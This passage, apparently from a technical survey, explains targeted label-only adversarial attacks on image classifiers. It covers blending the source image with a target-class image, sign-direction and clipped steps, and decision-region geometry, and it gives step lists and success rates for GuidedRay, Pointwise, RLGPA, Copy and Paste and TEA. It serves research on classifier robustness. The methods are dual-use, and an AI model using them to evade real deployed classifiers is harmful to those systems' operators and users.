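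Targeted label-only attacks often get looser limits. Yuan and colleagues used an L∞ limit of 0.03 on CIFAR images but 0.2 on ImageNet. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses limits on visual similarity, including a minimum SSIM (a measure of how well two images' structures match) of 0.95 for untargeted attacks but only 0.75 for targeted ones.

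The table shows the largest blend weight that each distance limit allows. The L2 rows apply to unrelated pictures, which are about 21 apart at 32 × 32 and 148 apart at 224 × 224. The L∞ rows apply to pairs in which at least one value is 0 in one picture and 1 in the other. The last column gives the ratio of target margin to source margin that a linear classifier would need for the label to change within the limit.

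| Limit | Where it comes from | Largest λ | Margin ratio m_t/m_s |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 0.5, at 32 × 32 | Croce and colleagues, CIFAR | 2.4% | 41 |
| L2 3.5, at 224 × 224 | The CIFAR limit, scaled up | 2.4% | 41 |
| L2 12, at 224 × 224 | The earlier worked example | 8.1% | 11 |
| L∞ 4/255 | Croce and colleagues, ImageNet | 1.6% | 63 |
| L∞ 8/255 | Croce and colleagues, CIFAR | 3.1% | 31 |
| L∞ 16/255 | Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet | 6.3% | 15 |
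| L∞ 0.2 | Yuan and colleagues, ImageNet | 20% | 4 |

At the stricter limits, blending works on a linear classifier only if the source image is much closer to the boundary than the target image is. The blend typically crosses the boundary at a much larger λ than these limits allow. If Reza and colleagues' images were also about 148 apart, their starting distance of 85 would put the crossing near λ = 0.57.

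### Clipping the blend to an L∞ limit

Under an L∞ limit, a single pixel can hold back the whole blend. If one value is black in the source image and white in the target image, a limit of 8/255 keeps λ at or below 3.1% for every other value too. An attacker can avoid this by raising λ further and clipping each value's change to the limit. With Δ = x_t − x_s, the change at position i is

λΔ_i if |λΔ_i| ≤ ε, and otherwise ε · sign(Δ_i)

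where sign(Δ_i) is +1 if the target image is brighter at that position and −1 if it is darker.

As λ grows, more values reach the limit. If the differences follow a normal distribution with the spread assumed above, and ε is 8/255, about 41% of the values have reached it at λ = 0.1, 87% at λ = 0.5 and 93% at λ = 1. Beyond λ = 1, the remaining differences also grow to the limit, and the result becomes

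x_s + ε · sign(x_t − x_s)

This is a step of size ε along the signs of the differences, the same kind of direction that GuidedRay tests. For λ up to 1, each clipped value lies between the two images' pixel values, so it is still valid. A full sign step can go below 0 or above 1, so the attacker must also clip the result to [0, 1].

Clipping uses much more of the allowed change. At ε = 8/255, an unclipped blend of two typical ImageNet pictures has an L2 perturbation of about 4.6, and a fully clipped one has about 12. In the three-pixel example, the unclipped blend reaches the target class at an L∞ perturbation of 0.15, while a sign step reaches it at 0.35/3 ≈ 0.117.

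The best L∞ perturbation for a linear classifier changes every value by the full limit in the direction of its weight's sign. In the example, a limit of 0.35/5 = 0.07 is enough. Yuan and colleagues searched only sign directions, partly because two strong gradient attacks, FGSM and PGD, often produce perturbations of this form.

Clipping removes the guarantee that the attack reaches the target class. Suppose the weights are (1, 1, 1) and the pictures differ by (0.9, −0.1, −0.1). Moving along the line raises the score, because the increase of 0.9 outweighs the two decreases of 0.1. A sign step uses only the signs of the differences, so it changes the values by (ε, −ε, −ε). This lowers the score by ε and moves the picture away from the target class.

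### Even the nearest pictures are far apart

Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that standard datasets rarely contain a target image almost identical to the source image, so an attacker is unlikely to avoid large perturbations by looking for one. For each dataset, the table gives the smallest and the average L∞ distance from a test image to the nearest training image of any other class. The percentages are the largest blend weights that stay within the limit Yang and colleagues used for each dataset.

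| Dataset | Limit ε | Closest pair | Largest λ | Average nearest picture | Largest λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.812 | 12% | 0.990 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.220 | 14% | 0.479 | 6.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.110 | 28% | 0.274 | 11% |
| Restricted ImageNet (9 classes) | 0.005 | 0.224 | 2.2% | 0.492 | 1.0% |

Yang and colleagues excluded a few duplicate, mislabelled or very noisy pictures from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, and shrank the ImageNet pictures to 64 × 64. The distances are also somewhat favourable to the attacker, because they are measured to the nearest picture from any wrong class, and the nearest picture from one chosen class is at least as far away.

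Yang and colleagues prove that if all classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier labels every picture correctly and withstands every perturbation smaller than r. The networks they trained were less robust than this, so the distance between classes is not enough to protect a classifier.

There is a limit to what blending can achieve just by moving the source image closer to another picture. Suppose a classifier gives each input the label of the nearest known picture, and the source image is one of the known pictures. If the target image is the nearest picture of another class, the label cannot change before the halfway point. Even the closest CIFAR-10 pair would then need an L∞ perturbation of 0.11, more than three times the limit of 0.031. Blending that pair can succeed within the limit only if the network switches to the target class in the first 14% of the line.

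## Which labels a classifier gives along the line

The point on the line where the label becomes t depends on the scores of all the classes, and other classes can score highest between the source and target images. These label changes follow a simple, predictable pattern in a linear classifier but are less regular in deep networks.

### A linear classifier enters the target class once

A linear classifier with many classes gives class k the score w_k·x + b_k and picks the class with the highest score. Class t outscores any one other class on one side of a flat surface, so the region labelled t is the overlap of several half-spaces. This region is convex, meaning it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Once a blend has the label t, so does every later blend up to the target image. The line therefore enters the target class exactly once, and bisection always finds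 that crossing.

The classifier can still give a third label in the middle of the line. Suppose the source class, the target class and a third class score 4, 0 and 3 on the source image, and 0, 4 and 3 on the target image. Their scores on a blend are 4 − 4λ, 4λ and 3. The third class leads between λ = 0.25 and λ = 0.75, so the crossing point is 0.75 instead of the 0.5 it would be without the third class. An untargeted attack could stop at 0.25, with a third of the perturbation that the targeted attack needs.

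The formula for two classes extends to this case. For each class k that scores higher than t on the source image, let m_s,k be its lead over t there, and let m_t,k be t's lead over k on the target image. The target class overtakes class k at the weight m_s,k/(m_s,k + m_t,k), and it must overtake all of them:

λ* = the largest value of m_s,k/(m_s,k + m_t,k) over all such classes k

In the example, t overtakes the source class at 4/8 = 0.5 and the third class at 3/4 = 0.75. Additional classes can delay the crossing but cannot make it earlier.

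### Third classes in deep networks

A deep network often gives the sum of two pictures a third label, different from that of either picture. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, added 1,000 random pairs of ImageNet pictures pixel by pixel and gave the sums to the network VGG-19. The sum had the same label as one of the two pictures in 445 cases and a third label in 555.

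Either picture in a pair could be the target image, so only about 22% of the sums would have the label an attacker wanted. A sum has twice the pixel values of the halfway blend, so the share of third labels may differ for real blends. But if halfway blends behave similarly, most crossings lie beyond λ = 0.5, which agrees with the earlier estimate of 0.57.

Zhang and colleagues also measured each picture's influence by correlating its 1,000 logits with those of the sum. In a linear classifier, two unrelated pictures with equally spread logits would each have a correlation of about 0.71. On VGG-19, when the sum kept one picture's label, the average correlations were 0.74 for the more influential picture and 0.27 for the other. The more influential picture supplied the label in 96% of these cases. When the sum received a third label, the correlations were closer together, at 0.63 and 0.33. One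 picture often largely determines the network's output while the other has little effect, so a target image that dominates its partner should produce an early crossing.

Classifiers also assign some ordinary blends to a third class. In *Closing the Gap*, Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2023) show bisection steps for eight randomly chosen CIFAR-10 pictures, each blended with various target images. They use these to illustrate that the search may end on a boundary between the target class and a third class, because the first blends are so distorted. They do not report how often this happens.

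### Confidence at the crossing point

A network's probabilities change continuously as the picture changes. At the crossing point, the target class must therefore tie with another class for the highest probability. If both have probability p and the remaining classes share a total of ρ, then 2p + ρ = 1, and

p = (1 − ρ)/2 ≤ 1/2

In the three-class example, the source class has a score of 1 at λ = 0.75, and the target class and the third class each have a score of 3. The source class therefore has a probability of 0.06, and the other two have 0.47 each.

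Zimmer and colleagues state the stronger proposition that the top probability is at most 1/2 *during* the bisection. Their proof assumes that the source and target classes' probabilities follow S-shaped curves along the line and that all other classes have negligible probability. It then shows that the two curves meet, which establishes the bound at that point, but a bisection also tests midpoints far from it.

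With only two classes, the proposition fails at every blend except the exact tie, since the larger of two probabilities that add up to 1 is at least 1/2. Take the earlier example with a crossing at 0.46, and suppose that the target class's probability is 1/(1 + e^(−20(λ − 0.46))). The first five queries then give these top probabilities:

| Query | Blend weight | Leading class | Top probability |
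|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Target | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.25 | Source | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.375 | Source | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | Source | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.46875 | Target | 0.54 |

The top probability approaches 1/2 from above as the search nears the tie. Every bisection ends near a tie, so the bound there is still useful to Zimmer's group, whose defence acts only on low-confidence inputs.

Low confidence alone does not identify a blend. Zimmer and colleagues found that 90% of correctly classified, unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures had a confidence above 0.9. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, only 80% had a confidence above 0.5, so about one in five ordinary pictures had a confidence as low as that of a blend at the boundary.

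### Whether the line can leave the target class again

The class regions of deep networks are not convex, so a line can enter the target class, leave it and return. In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) mixed ImageNet pictures that a network had given the same label. A random mixture of two pictures kept the label about 80% of the time on each of three networks. Mixtures of more pictures kept it much less often. One line between two pictures with the same label passed through four other classes.

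*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) examines the lines between all pairs of correctly classified ship images in a test set. Of these lines, 89% stayed in the ship class along their whole length. Every image had such lines to at least 220 others, and a chain of such lines connected every pair.

Both experiments used lines between two real pictures of the same class. In a blending attack, the relevant stretch runs from the first crossing to the target image, so the rates there may differ. The measured rates are still high enough to justify checking the line in coarse steps before bisecting.

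Newer networks show the same behaviour. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) blended four pictures with the same predicted label, varying the proportions to form a surface with the pictures at its corners. They did this 1,000 times for each of six ImageNet networks and recorded how often every tested blend on a surface kept the label.

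| Network | Surfaces that kept the label throughout |
|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 6.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 8.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 15.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 27.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 38.6% |
| Swin-T | 41.5% |

These rates are lower than 80% or 89% because a surface contains far more blends than a line, and it fails if even one blend gets a different label. The three more recent designs did best, but each network was tested on its own set of pictures. For ConvNeXt-Tiny and Swin-T, reordering the same four pictures changed the outcome for about one class in five. So the ranking is weak evidence that newer designs have more regular class regions.

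The straight-line behaviour seems to come from training. On CIFAR-100, an average of 82% of the blends on a four-picture surface kept the label in trained networks, compared with 7% in networks with random weights. Swaminathan and Akgün had to adjust the random networks' scores because these networks otherwise give almost every picture the same label.

When a surface left the class, they used gradients to move the stray points back. This let them fill all 6,000 loops formed by the surfaces' edges, at a resolution of half a grey level. In a test on an artificial region with a known hole, the method correctly failed to fill a loop around the hole unless the hole was smaller than the resolution. The class regions thus appear to be connected and free of large holes, although straight blends often pass outside them.

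### A target-class region next to the source image

Fawzi and colleagues also tested whether a curved path between two pictures with the same label could keep that label when the straight line does not. Their algorithm takes the midpoint of the straight line. If the midpoint has another label, the algorithm moves it by the smallest perturbation that restores the original one. It then repeats the procedure on both halves until every sampled point has the original label.

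One of their experiments closely resembles the blending attack. It linked a real picture of a class to an adversarial image that looked like something else but that the network CaffeNet put in the same class. The real picture serves as the target image, and the adversarial image is almost identical to a source image. The algorithm found a path for all 1,000 pairs. The paths had about ten corner points and were on average 0.01% longer than the straight line.

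A path with so little extra length must stay very close to the line. If it is longer than the line by a fraction δ, it can stray sideways by at most about √(δ/2) times the distance between its ends. For δ = 0.0001 this is 0.7% of that distance, or about 1 for two ImageNet pictures 148 apart. Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack needed perturbations of about the same size to reach a random target class.

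Without such corrections, the straight line leaves the target class and enters it again. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, made targeted adversarial examples from 1,000 images and followed the straight line from each to a real image of the target class. A ResNet-50 gave the target class high confidence at both ends, but its median confidence in that class fell almost to zero in between. A blend follows nearly the same line, but it starts at the unaltered source image, just outside the nearby part of the target class, so it has to reach the distant part that contains the real target image.

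Balasubramanian's group then looked for better endpoints with an algorithm called Level Set Traversal, which needs gradients. In the terms used here, it starts at the target image and moves towards the source image while keeping the label t:

1. Compute the difference between the source image and the current picture.
2. Remove the part of this difference that lies along the gradient of the loss for class t, so that moving along the rest barely changes the confidence in t.
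3. Take a step in the remaining direction, and add a small correction that raises the confidence in t.
4. Stop if the confidence has fallen too far below its initial value, or after a fixed number of steps.

They ran it from each of about 1,000 ImageNet images towards five others. The results looked nearly identical to the source images, but the networks assigned them to the target class. Confidence also stayed high all along the straight line from the target image to the result. The table converts the reported root-mean-square distances to L2 distances at 224 × 224. DeiT-S is a transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

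| Network | L2 distance to source image | L∞ distance | Confidence in t on the target image | Average confidence along the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.1 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 11 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| DeiT-S | 4.3 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 18 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

On the ordinary ResNet-50, the high-confidence line and the blending line both start at the target image and end 3.1 apart. At blend weight λ, they are (1 − λ) × 3.1 apart. A blend with λ = 0.3 is typically 44 away from the source image but only about 2.2 away from a picture that the network confidently labels t. The crossing point therefore depends on small details of the line as well as on the share of the target image. An attacker who sees only labels cannot compute the small sideways change that would keep the label t.

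Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the high-confidence region as star-like, with the target image at its centre and an arm towards each source image they tried. Confidence is less reliably high between the arms. In triangles formed by the target image and two of the results, the ordinary ResNet-50's average confidence was only 0.56.

*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of Fawzi's study, suggests why a picture must be blended so far before its label changes. It found that the boundary near CIFAR-10 pictures is almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. The curved directions are similar for different pictures, and the networks are especially sensitive to changes along them. The researchers took the 200 most important of these directions, out of 3,072 dimensions, and measured what fraction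 of a perturbation's length lay within them. For two networks, the fraction was 0.64 and 0.60 for adversarial perturbations and 0.25 for random noise, but only 0.10 and 0.09 for the difference between two random pictures. Blending moves a picture along such a difference, so only about 1% of the perturbation's squared length lies in the sensitive directions.

### Training on blends

Some networks have already seen blends during training. *mixup* (2017) introduced a training method that mixes both the pictures and their labels. It draws two training pictures x_i and x_j and a random weight μ, and trains the network on

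x = (1 − μ)x_i + μx_j,  y = (1 − μ)y_i + μy_j

where the label y_i is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". A setting called α controls how strongly the method mixes, and ordinary training is the limit as α approaches 0. Blends of three or more pictures cost more and brought no further benefit in preliminary tests. The aim is to make the network behave linearly between training pictures and to reduce erratic changes there.

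If a network learned this task perfectly, the source class would have probability 1 − λ along the line and the target class would have probability λ, so no third class would appear and the only crossing would be at λ* = 0.5. The blending attack would then need a perturbation of about 10 for unrelated CIFAR pictures and 74 for ImageNet ones. There would be no early crossings, but also no late ones, so the average perturbation would not necessarily rise. Real networks learn the task only approximately. The training target also covers only the lines between pictures, so it does not specify what the network should output when an attacker leaves the line.

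Boundary thickness measures how gradually a network's confidence changes between two classes. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, define it for pairs of pictures x_1 and x_2 with predicted labels i and j:

Θ = E[ ‖x_1 − x_2‖ · ∫₀¹ I{α < f_i(x(u)) − f_j(x(u)) < β} du ],  x(u) = ux_1 + (1 − u)x_2

Here f_i is the probability of class i, and I is 1 where the condition in braces holds and 0 elsewhere. The integral is the share of the line on which f_i exceeds f_j by more than α and less than β. Multiplying by the distance between the pictures turns this share into a length, and E averages over pairs of pictures. This α is unrelated to the α in mixup.

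Yang and Khanna's group used α = 0 and β = 0.75. For a linear classifier with two classes, the lead reaches 0.75 at a score of ln 7, so the thickness along w is ln 7/‖w‖ ≈ 1.95/‖w‖. The thickness and the perturbation are both longer along the blending direction by a factor of 1/cos θ.

In measurements on 320 CIFAR-10 pictures at a time, for several kinds of network, mixup produced thicker boundaries than ordinary training with weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Training without weight decay produced the thinnest. Mixup also provably achieves the best worst-case thickness in a simplified setting.

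Thickness constrains the crossing point only loosely. If the line contains just the source and target classes and one crossing, the stretch the formula counts lies entirely before the crossing, so its length is at most λ*d. With perfect mixup, the source class's lead is 1 − 2λ, so the counted stretch runs from λ = 0.125 to 0.5 and the thickness is 0.375d. With an abrupt boundary, the thickness is almost zero wherever the crossing is. The measured values don't show where the crossing is, because Yang, Khanna and colleagues paired each picture with an adversarial example at most 1.0 away, while unrelated CIFAR pictures are about 21 apart.

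### GuidedRay and the loss of the straight line's guarantee

GuidedRay moves every pixel value by the same amount r towards the target image's side. Its path is

x_s + r · sign(x_t − x_s)

A blend always reaches the target class, but in the ImageNet scans by Yuan and colleagues, nine in ten paths along the sign direction never reached it. These paths can miss the target class because they do not pass through the target image. If the pixel differences follow a normal distribution, the sign direction is about 37° away from the straight line between the two images. After covering the distance d between them, the path is still 0.64d from the target image, or about 94 for typical ImageNet pictures. The scan ended at r = 1, where clipping to the valid range makes every value either 0 or 1. The resulting image has only extreme colours, and the classifier is not guaranteed to label it t.

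To address this, GuidedRay tries many directions. Yuan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with sets of 200 candidate directions, which they made by adding noise to the target image, mixing it with another image of its class, or replacing it with another image of its class. They grouped the candidates by how many of their signs differed from those of the original direction.

| Signs changed | Success of a single direction | Sets with at least one success |
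|---|---|---|
| 3% | 38% | 73% |
| 26% | 39% | 92% |
| 43% | 40% | 98% |

The varied directions were hardly better individually, but they were less likely to all fail. On ImageNet, 55% of the most varied sets contained a successful direction, compared with 6% for RayS, an older sign-based attack that does not use a target image.

The attack gets its candidate directions from altered target images and tests each with one query. After the first success, it bisects along that direction to find the boundary. It then flips the signs of progressively smaller blocks of pixels and keeps each flip that brings the boundary closer.

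In the reported results with unaltered target images, 43% of directions passed the one-query test on CIFAR-10, 38% on CIFAR-100 and 47% on ImageNet. The scan tried 200 distances along the same kind of path, so it should have succeeded at least about as often, but on ImageNet it succeeded only 10% of the time. This might be because the scan clipped pixel values to the valid range and the formula for the test does not. Yuan's group does not discuss the difference.

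In the full attack, GuidedRay succeeded more often than all five attacks in the comparison, given one target image and the same L∞ limit.

| Dataset | Limit ε | GuidedRay, 1,000 queries | Best other attack | GuidedRay, 5,000 queries | Best other attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 31% | 14% | 81% | 70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | 5% | 2% | 30% | 26% |
| ImageNet | 0.2 | 25% | 18% | 40% | 36% |

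Most of the advantage seems to come from the variety of candidates. On CIFAR-100, starting RayS from the signs of a single target image improved it only modestly. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the block search with random flips, GuidedRay's success rate after 5,000 queries fell from 81% to 70% on CIFAR-10 and from 30% to 23% on CIFAR-100. Both rates were still far higher than those of the original RayS.

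Finding a direction that reaches the target class remains the main obstacle on ImageNet. With one target image and up to 10,000 queries, GuidedRay found one in 42% of cases, barely more than the 40% in which the full attack met the limit after 5,000 queries. With ten target images, it found one in 75% of cases, and the average number of queries used in the search fell from 6,264 to 3,289.

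## Copying or blending only parts of the target image

A uniform blend changes every pixel where the source and target images differ, but most of these changes hardly affect the classifier. An attacker can often get a smaller perturbation by mixing in only some parts of the target image.

### One weight per pixel

A mask M gives each position in the picture its own blend weight between 0 and 1:

x = (1 − M)⊙x_s + M⊙x_t

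The symbol ⊙ means multiplication position by position. A weight of 0 keeps the source value and a weight of 1 copies the target value. The ordinary blend is the special case where every weight equals λ. With Δ = x_t − x_s, the perturbation is M⊙Δ and its L2 length is √(Σ M_i²Δ_i²), so positions with weight 0 add nothing to it.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the best mask can be written exactly. It changes the value at position i by μw_i, where w_i is the classifier's weight at that position, but limits the change so that the value can only move toward the target image's value and not past it. The number μ is just large enough for the score to reach zero. Without the limits, this would be the shortest possible perturbation.

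In the three-pixel example, w = (2, −2, 1) and Δ = (0.6, −0.4, −0.6). The mask gives the third pixel weight 0, because blending it lowers the target class's score. The other two pixels change by 0.0875 each, so the perturbation has length 0.124, compared with 0.235 for the uniform blend and 0.117 for the shortest possible perturbation. Adding 97 pixels that the classifier ignores raised the uniform blend's perturbation to 1.01, but the mask does not change those pixels, so its perturbation stays at 0.124.

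### When a region beats the whole picture

An attacker who sees only labels does not know w, so they cannot compute this mask. They can still guess a region, keep the source image everywhere else, and bisect the blend weight inside the region.

Let q be the region's share of the squared distance between the two pictures, and e its share of the score difference w·Δ, which measures the evidence for the target class. The label then changes at a weight of λ*/e instead of λ*, while the distance to cover falls from d to √q · d. The perturbation is

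(√q/e) · λ*d

The region therefore gives a smaller perturbation than the full blend if its share of the evidence, e, is larger than √q, where q is its share of the squared distance. A region with a tenth of the squared distance must hold more than 32% of the evidence. If it holds 80%, the perturbation falls by about 60%, which would reduce the typical starting distance on ImageNet from 85 to about 34.

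The share e can exceed 1 if the rest of the picture counts against the target class. In the example, the first two pixels have e = 1.43 and q = 0.59. Blending only those two gives a perturbation of 0.126, almost as small as the best mask's.

A blend restricted to a region can also fail, because if e is smaller than λ*, even copying the whole region does not change the label to t. The methods below avoid this by either starting from an image already labeled t and removing parts of it, or testing many regions until one works.

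### Restoring one pixel at a time

The Pointwise attack, another of the baselines in the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, starts from an image with the label t and undoes the changes one at a time. In its simplest form it works as follows:

```
POINTWISE (x, x_s, t)
    repeat
        for each pixel i where x differs from x_s
            x′ ← x with pixel i set to its source value
            if classifier(x′) = t then x ← x′
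    until a full pass restores nothing
    return x
```

The result depends on the order in which the attack tries to restore pixels. In the three-pixel example, suppose the attack starts from the target image and tries pixels 1, 2 and 3 in turn. Restoring pixel 1 loses the target label, but restoring pixels 2 and 3 does not, so the attack ends with only pixel 1 changed, by 0.6. In the order 3, 1, 2, it can restore pixels 3 and 1 but not pixel 2, so it ends with only pixel 2 changed, by 0.4.

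Foolbox's implementation of Pointwise runs a separate binary search for each value between the starting image and the original, so a value can also end up partway between the two. In the example, this reduces the single remaining change to 0.175 in either order. That is smaller than the uniform blend's 0.235, although all the change is in one pixel.

Pointwise is slow because each query tests only a small part of the image. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so one pass takes about 50,000 queries even if the attacker restores all three colour values of a pixel together. In *RLGPA*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) gave Pointwise 20,000 queries for each of 200 targeted attacks on ImageNet images. In the median attack, 66% of the values still differed from the source image at the end.

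Pointwise did far better in their untargeted tests, where the median was 0.24% of the values after 2,000 queries. It could not have restored most of a picture one pixel at a time in so few queries, so its starting images presumably differed from the originals at few pixels. Sparse noise can produce such a starting image when any wrong label will do, but a real picture of the target class differs from the source image almost everywhere.

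### Searching over sets of pixels

Pointwise is a sparse attack, which means it tries to change as few values as possible. The number of changed values is the L0 distance, and dividing it by the total number of values gives the sparsity. Each weight in the mask is either 0 or 1, so n values allow 2^n masks. Finding the best mask is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. *Sparse-RS* (2020), which attacks classifiers that return scores, points out that such binary constraints are awkward even for methods with gradients, and uses random search instead.

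SparseEvo (2022) runs an evolutionary search using only the classifier's predicted labels. It maintains several on-off masks, combines and alters them, and keeps the better ones, so a single query can test removing many pixels.

RLGPA, the method of Zhou and colleagues, also restores pixels in groups. A standard group contains 0.2% of the values that still differ from the source image, so a pass over all the groups takes about 500 queries regardless of the image's size. If every pass restored half the groups, eight passes, or about 4,000 queries, would leave 0.4% of the values changed.

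The steps are:

1. Divide the values that still differ from the source image into groups.
2. Put the groups in order. One rule starts with the smallest changes, another with the largest, and a third with values whose earlier restorations tended to keep the label.
3. Restore one group and query the classifier. Keep the restoration if the label is still t, and undo it otherwise.
4. After at most 32 tests, form new groups from the values that remain changed. A small neural network chooses the next ordering rule and group size from the progress so far.

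The table gives the median share of values that still differed from the source image in targeted attacks. Zhou's group used 100 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-18 and 200 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50.

| Dataset | Queries | Pointwise | SparseEvo | RLGPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 42% | 2.1% | 8.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 22% | 1.8% | 0.85% |
| ImageNet | 10,000 | 75% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
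| ImageNet | 20,000 | 66% | 0.70% | 0.34% |

RLGPA's lead comes more from regrouping than from learning which rules to use. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, the full method left a median of 24.5 changed values. Always using the third ordering rule with standard groups left 25.5, which is not significantly different, while keeping the original groups throughout left 128. An attacker could therefore get most of the benefit without reinforcement learning.

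A perturbation that changes few values can still have a large L2 distance. If an attacker copies a share s of the values from an unrelated image, and those values differ by typical amounts, the L2 distance is about √s · 148 for 224 × 224 images. By this estimate, RLGPA's 0.34% gives a distance of about 8.6, and SparseEvo's 0.70% gives about 12. Attacks that minimise L2 directly reached about 4 after the same 20,000 queries, although on different pairs of images.

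*SegPAR* (2026) adapts sparse label-only attacks from whole-image classification to segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel. It also introduces an attack that organises its search by class.

### How few values can be enough

*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019), by Adi Shamir and colleagues, argues that such small sets should be expected. When a network divides a high-dimensional space into a limited number of labelled regions, adversarial examples that differ from the original input in only a few coordinates follow naturally. The number of changes needed is roughly the number of classes, regardless of how many pixels the image has.

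A linear classifier with L classes shows why. The label is t if t outscores each of the other L − 1 classes. Choose any L − 1 positions, change only those, and require t's lead over every other class to become the same as on the target image:

(w_t − w_k)·δ = (w_t − w_k)·(x_t − x_s) for every class k ≠ t

This gives L − 1 equations in L − 1 unknowns, which have exactly one solution unless the weights at the chosen positions are linearly dependent. The resulting image has the same score differences as the target image, so it gets the label t. On CIFAR-10, 9 of the 3,072 values are enough, and on ImageNet, 999 of the 150,528 values are enough.

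The argument assumes that the attacker may change the chosen values by any amount. In the three-pixel example, changing one pixel is enough because there are two classes. But if that pixel is the third, its value must rise from 0.9 to 1.25, which is outside the valid range. When values must stay within that range, the attacker may need to change more of them or choose them carefully. A mask restricts the attacker further, because it keeps every value between those of the source and target images. It cannot raise the third pixel's value, because the target image is darker there.

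In a deep network, the weights effectively change from one region of input space to another, so the linear solution may cross into a region where its equations no longer hold. An argument for deep networks has to account for these changes. The linear solution also requires knowledge of the network that a label-only attacker lacks.

For comparison, Zhou and colleagues ran σ-zero, a sparse gradient-based attack. Its median targeted perturbation changed about 11 values on CIFAR-10, which is still of the predicted order. On ImageNet it changed about 135, well below 999. This is possible because the equations are stricter than an attack requires. The target class only has to rank first, and many of the other classes were never close to doing so.

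### Pasting patches of the target class

Restoring pixels takes many queries because the attack begins with the whole target image. *Copy and Paste* (Diehl, Brunner and Knoll, 2019) instead begins with the source image and adds small pieces of target images, chosen to contain the evidence for the target class. The result is intended as a better starting point for an existing label-only attack.

The method has five steps:

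1. Take several pictures of the target class and use a surrogate model to compute a saliency map for each. The map marks the pixels that most affect the label, such as an animal's eyes and nose.
2. Smooth and amplify each map heavily, so that it covers connected patches instead of scattered pixels.
3. Scale and move the patches at random and blend them into the source image. Make 50 candidates in this way.
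4. Sort the candidates by their distance from the source image, which takes no queries.
5. Submit them in that order and keep the first one with the label t.

Diehl and colleagues found a starting point for every picture in their test, typically within the first ten candidates. If all 50 candidates failed, the attacker could enlarge the patches or use a full picture of the target class, which restores the guarantee. The surrogate model only helps to cut out the object, so another segmentation method could replace it.

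They tested the method against an Inception v3 network on 1,000 ImageNet pictures of 299 × 299 pixels, each with a random target class. Each attack continued from its starting image with a version of the Boundary Attack and succeeded once the L2 distance from the original picture fell below 25.89. This limit is loose, since it allows a change of 0.05 to every pixel value. It is equivalent to about 19 at 224 × 224. The comparison method started from the closest available picture of the target class. The percentages below are success rates after the given number of queries, including those used to find the starting image.

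| Starting point | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest target-class picture | 4% | 9% | 46% | 80% | 5,485 |
| Pasted patches | 29% | 38% | 75% | 90% | 1,541 |
| Pasted patches, tuned attack | 32% | 49% | 86% | 96% | 1,028 |

The patches alone reduced the median by 72%. The 81% reduction also reflects new settings for the attack that follows, and the comparison method was not tuned in the same way. The advantage is greatest at the beginning, with a sevenfold increase in the success rate after 500 queries.

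Some pasted images met the limit without refinement, including one with a patch of garter snake that succeeded on the first query. Unrelated pictures are about 198 apart at 299 × 299, so under a limit of 25.89 a fully copied patch can cover roughly (25.89/198)² ≈ 1.7% of the picture, a square of about 39 × 39 pixels. The patch can be larger if its colours resemble the surroundings or if the attacker blends it in at partial weight. People can often see such a patch, so whether the image should count as adversarial is debatable.

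The small region also makes later refinement easier, because the Boundary Attack can limit its search to the pixels that differ from the source image. A 39 × 39 patch has 4,563 colour values, compared with 268,203 in the whole image.

The test is weaker evidence about other classifiers because the surrogate was an Inception-ResNet, a close relative of the network under attack. The two may depend on similar pixels. The heavy smoothing should make this similarity matter less, but the experiment does not measure by how much.

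### Keeping the edges

TEA, or Targeted Edge-informed Attack (2025), starts from the complete target image, keeps its edges, and moves the smoother areas towards the source image. Edges are places where brightness or colour changes abruptly, such as the outline of a bird against the sky. They cover a small part of most pictures but contain much of the information about shape. The sky adds to the distance from the source image, but its colour can usually change without affecting the label. TEA needs neither a surrogate model nor a segmentation of the object.

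If E_i measures the strength of the target image's edge at position i, from 0 in a flat area to 1 on a strong edge, a simple update of this kind is

x ← x + α(1 − E)⊙(x_s − x)

with a small step size α. The attacker keeps the new image if its label is still t. After k accepted steps from the target image, the mask's weights are

M_i = (1 − α(1 − E_i))^k

After ten steps with α = 0.1, the weight is still 1 at a strong edge, but it has fallen to 0.60 where E_i = 0.5 and to 0.35 in a flat area. The image therefore fades unevenly towards the source image, and the outlines of the target image disappear last.

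TEA first applies such changes to the whole picture. It then changes patches of random size and position, because a change that would lose the label if made everywhere may still work in one part of the picture. Once progress slows, usually after about 600 queries, another attack can continue from the result.

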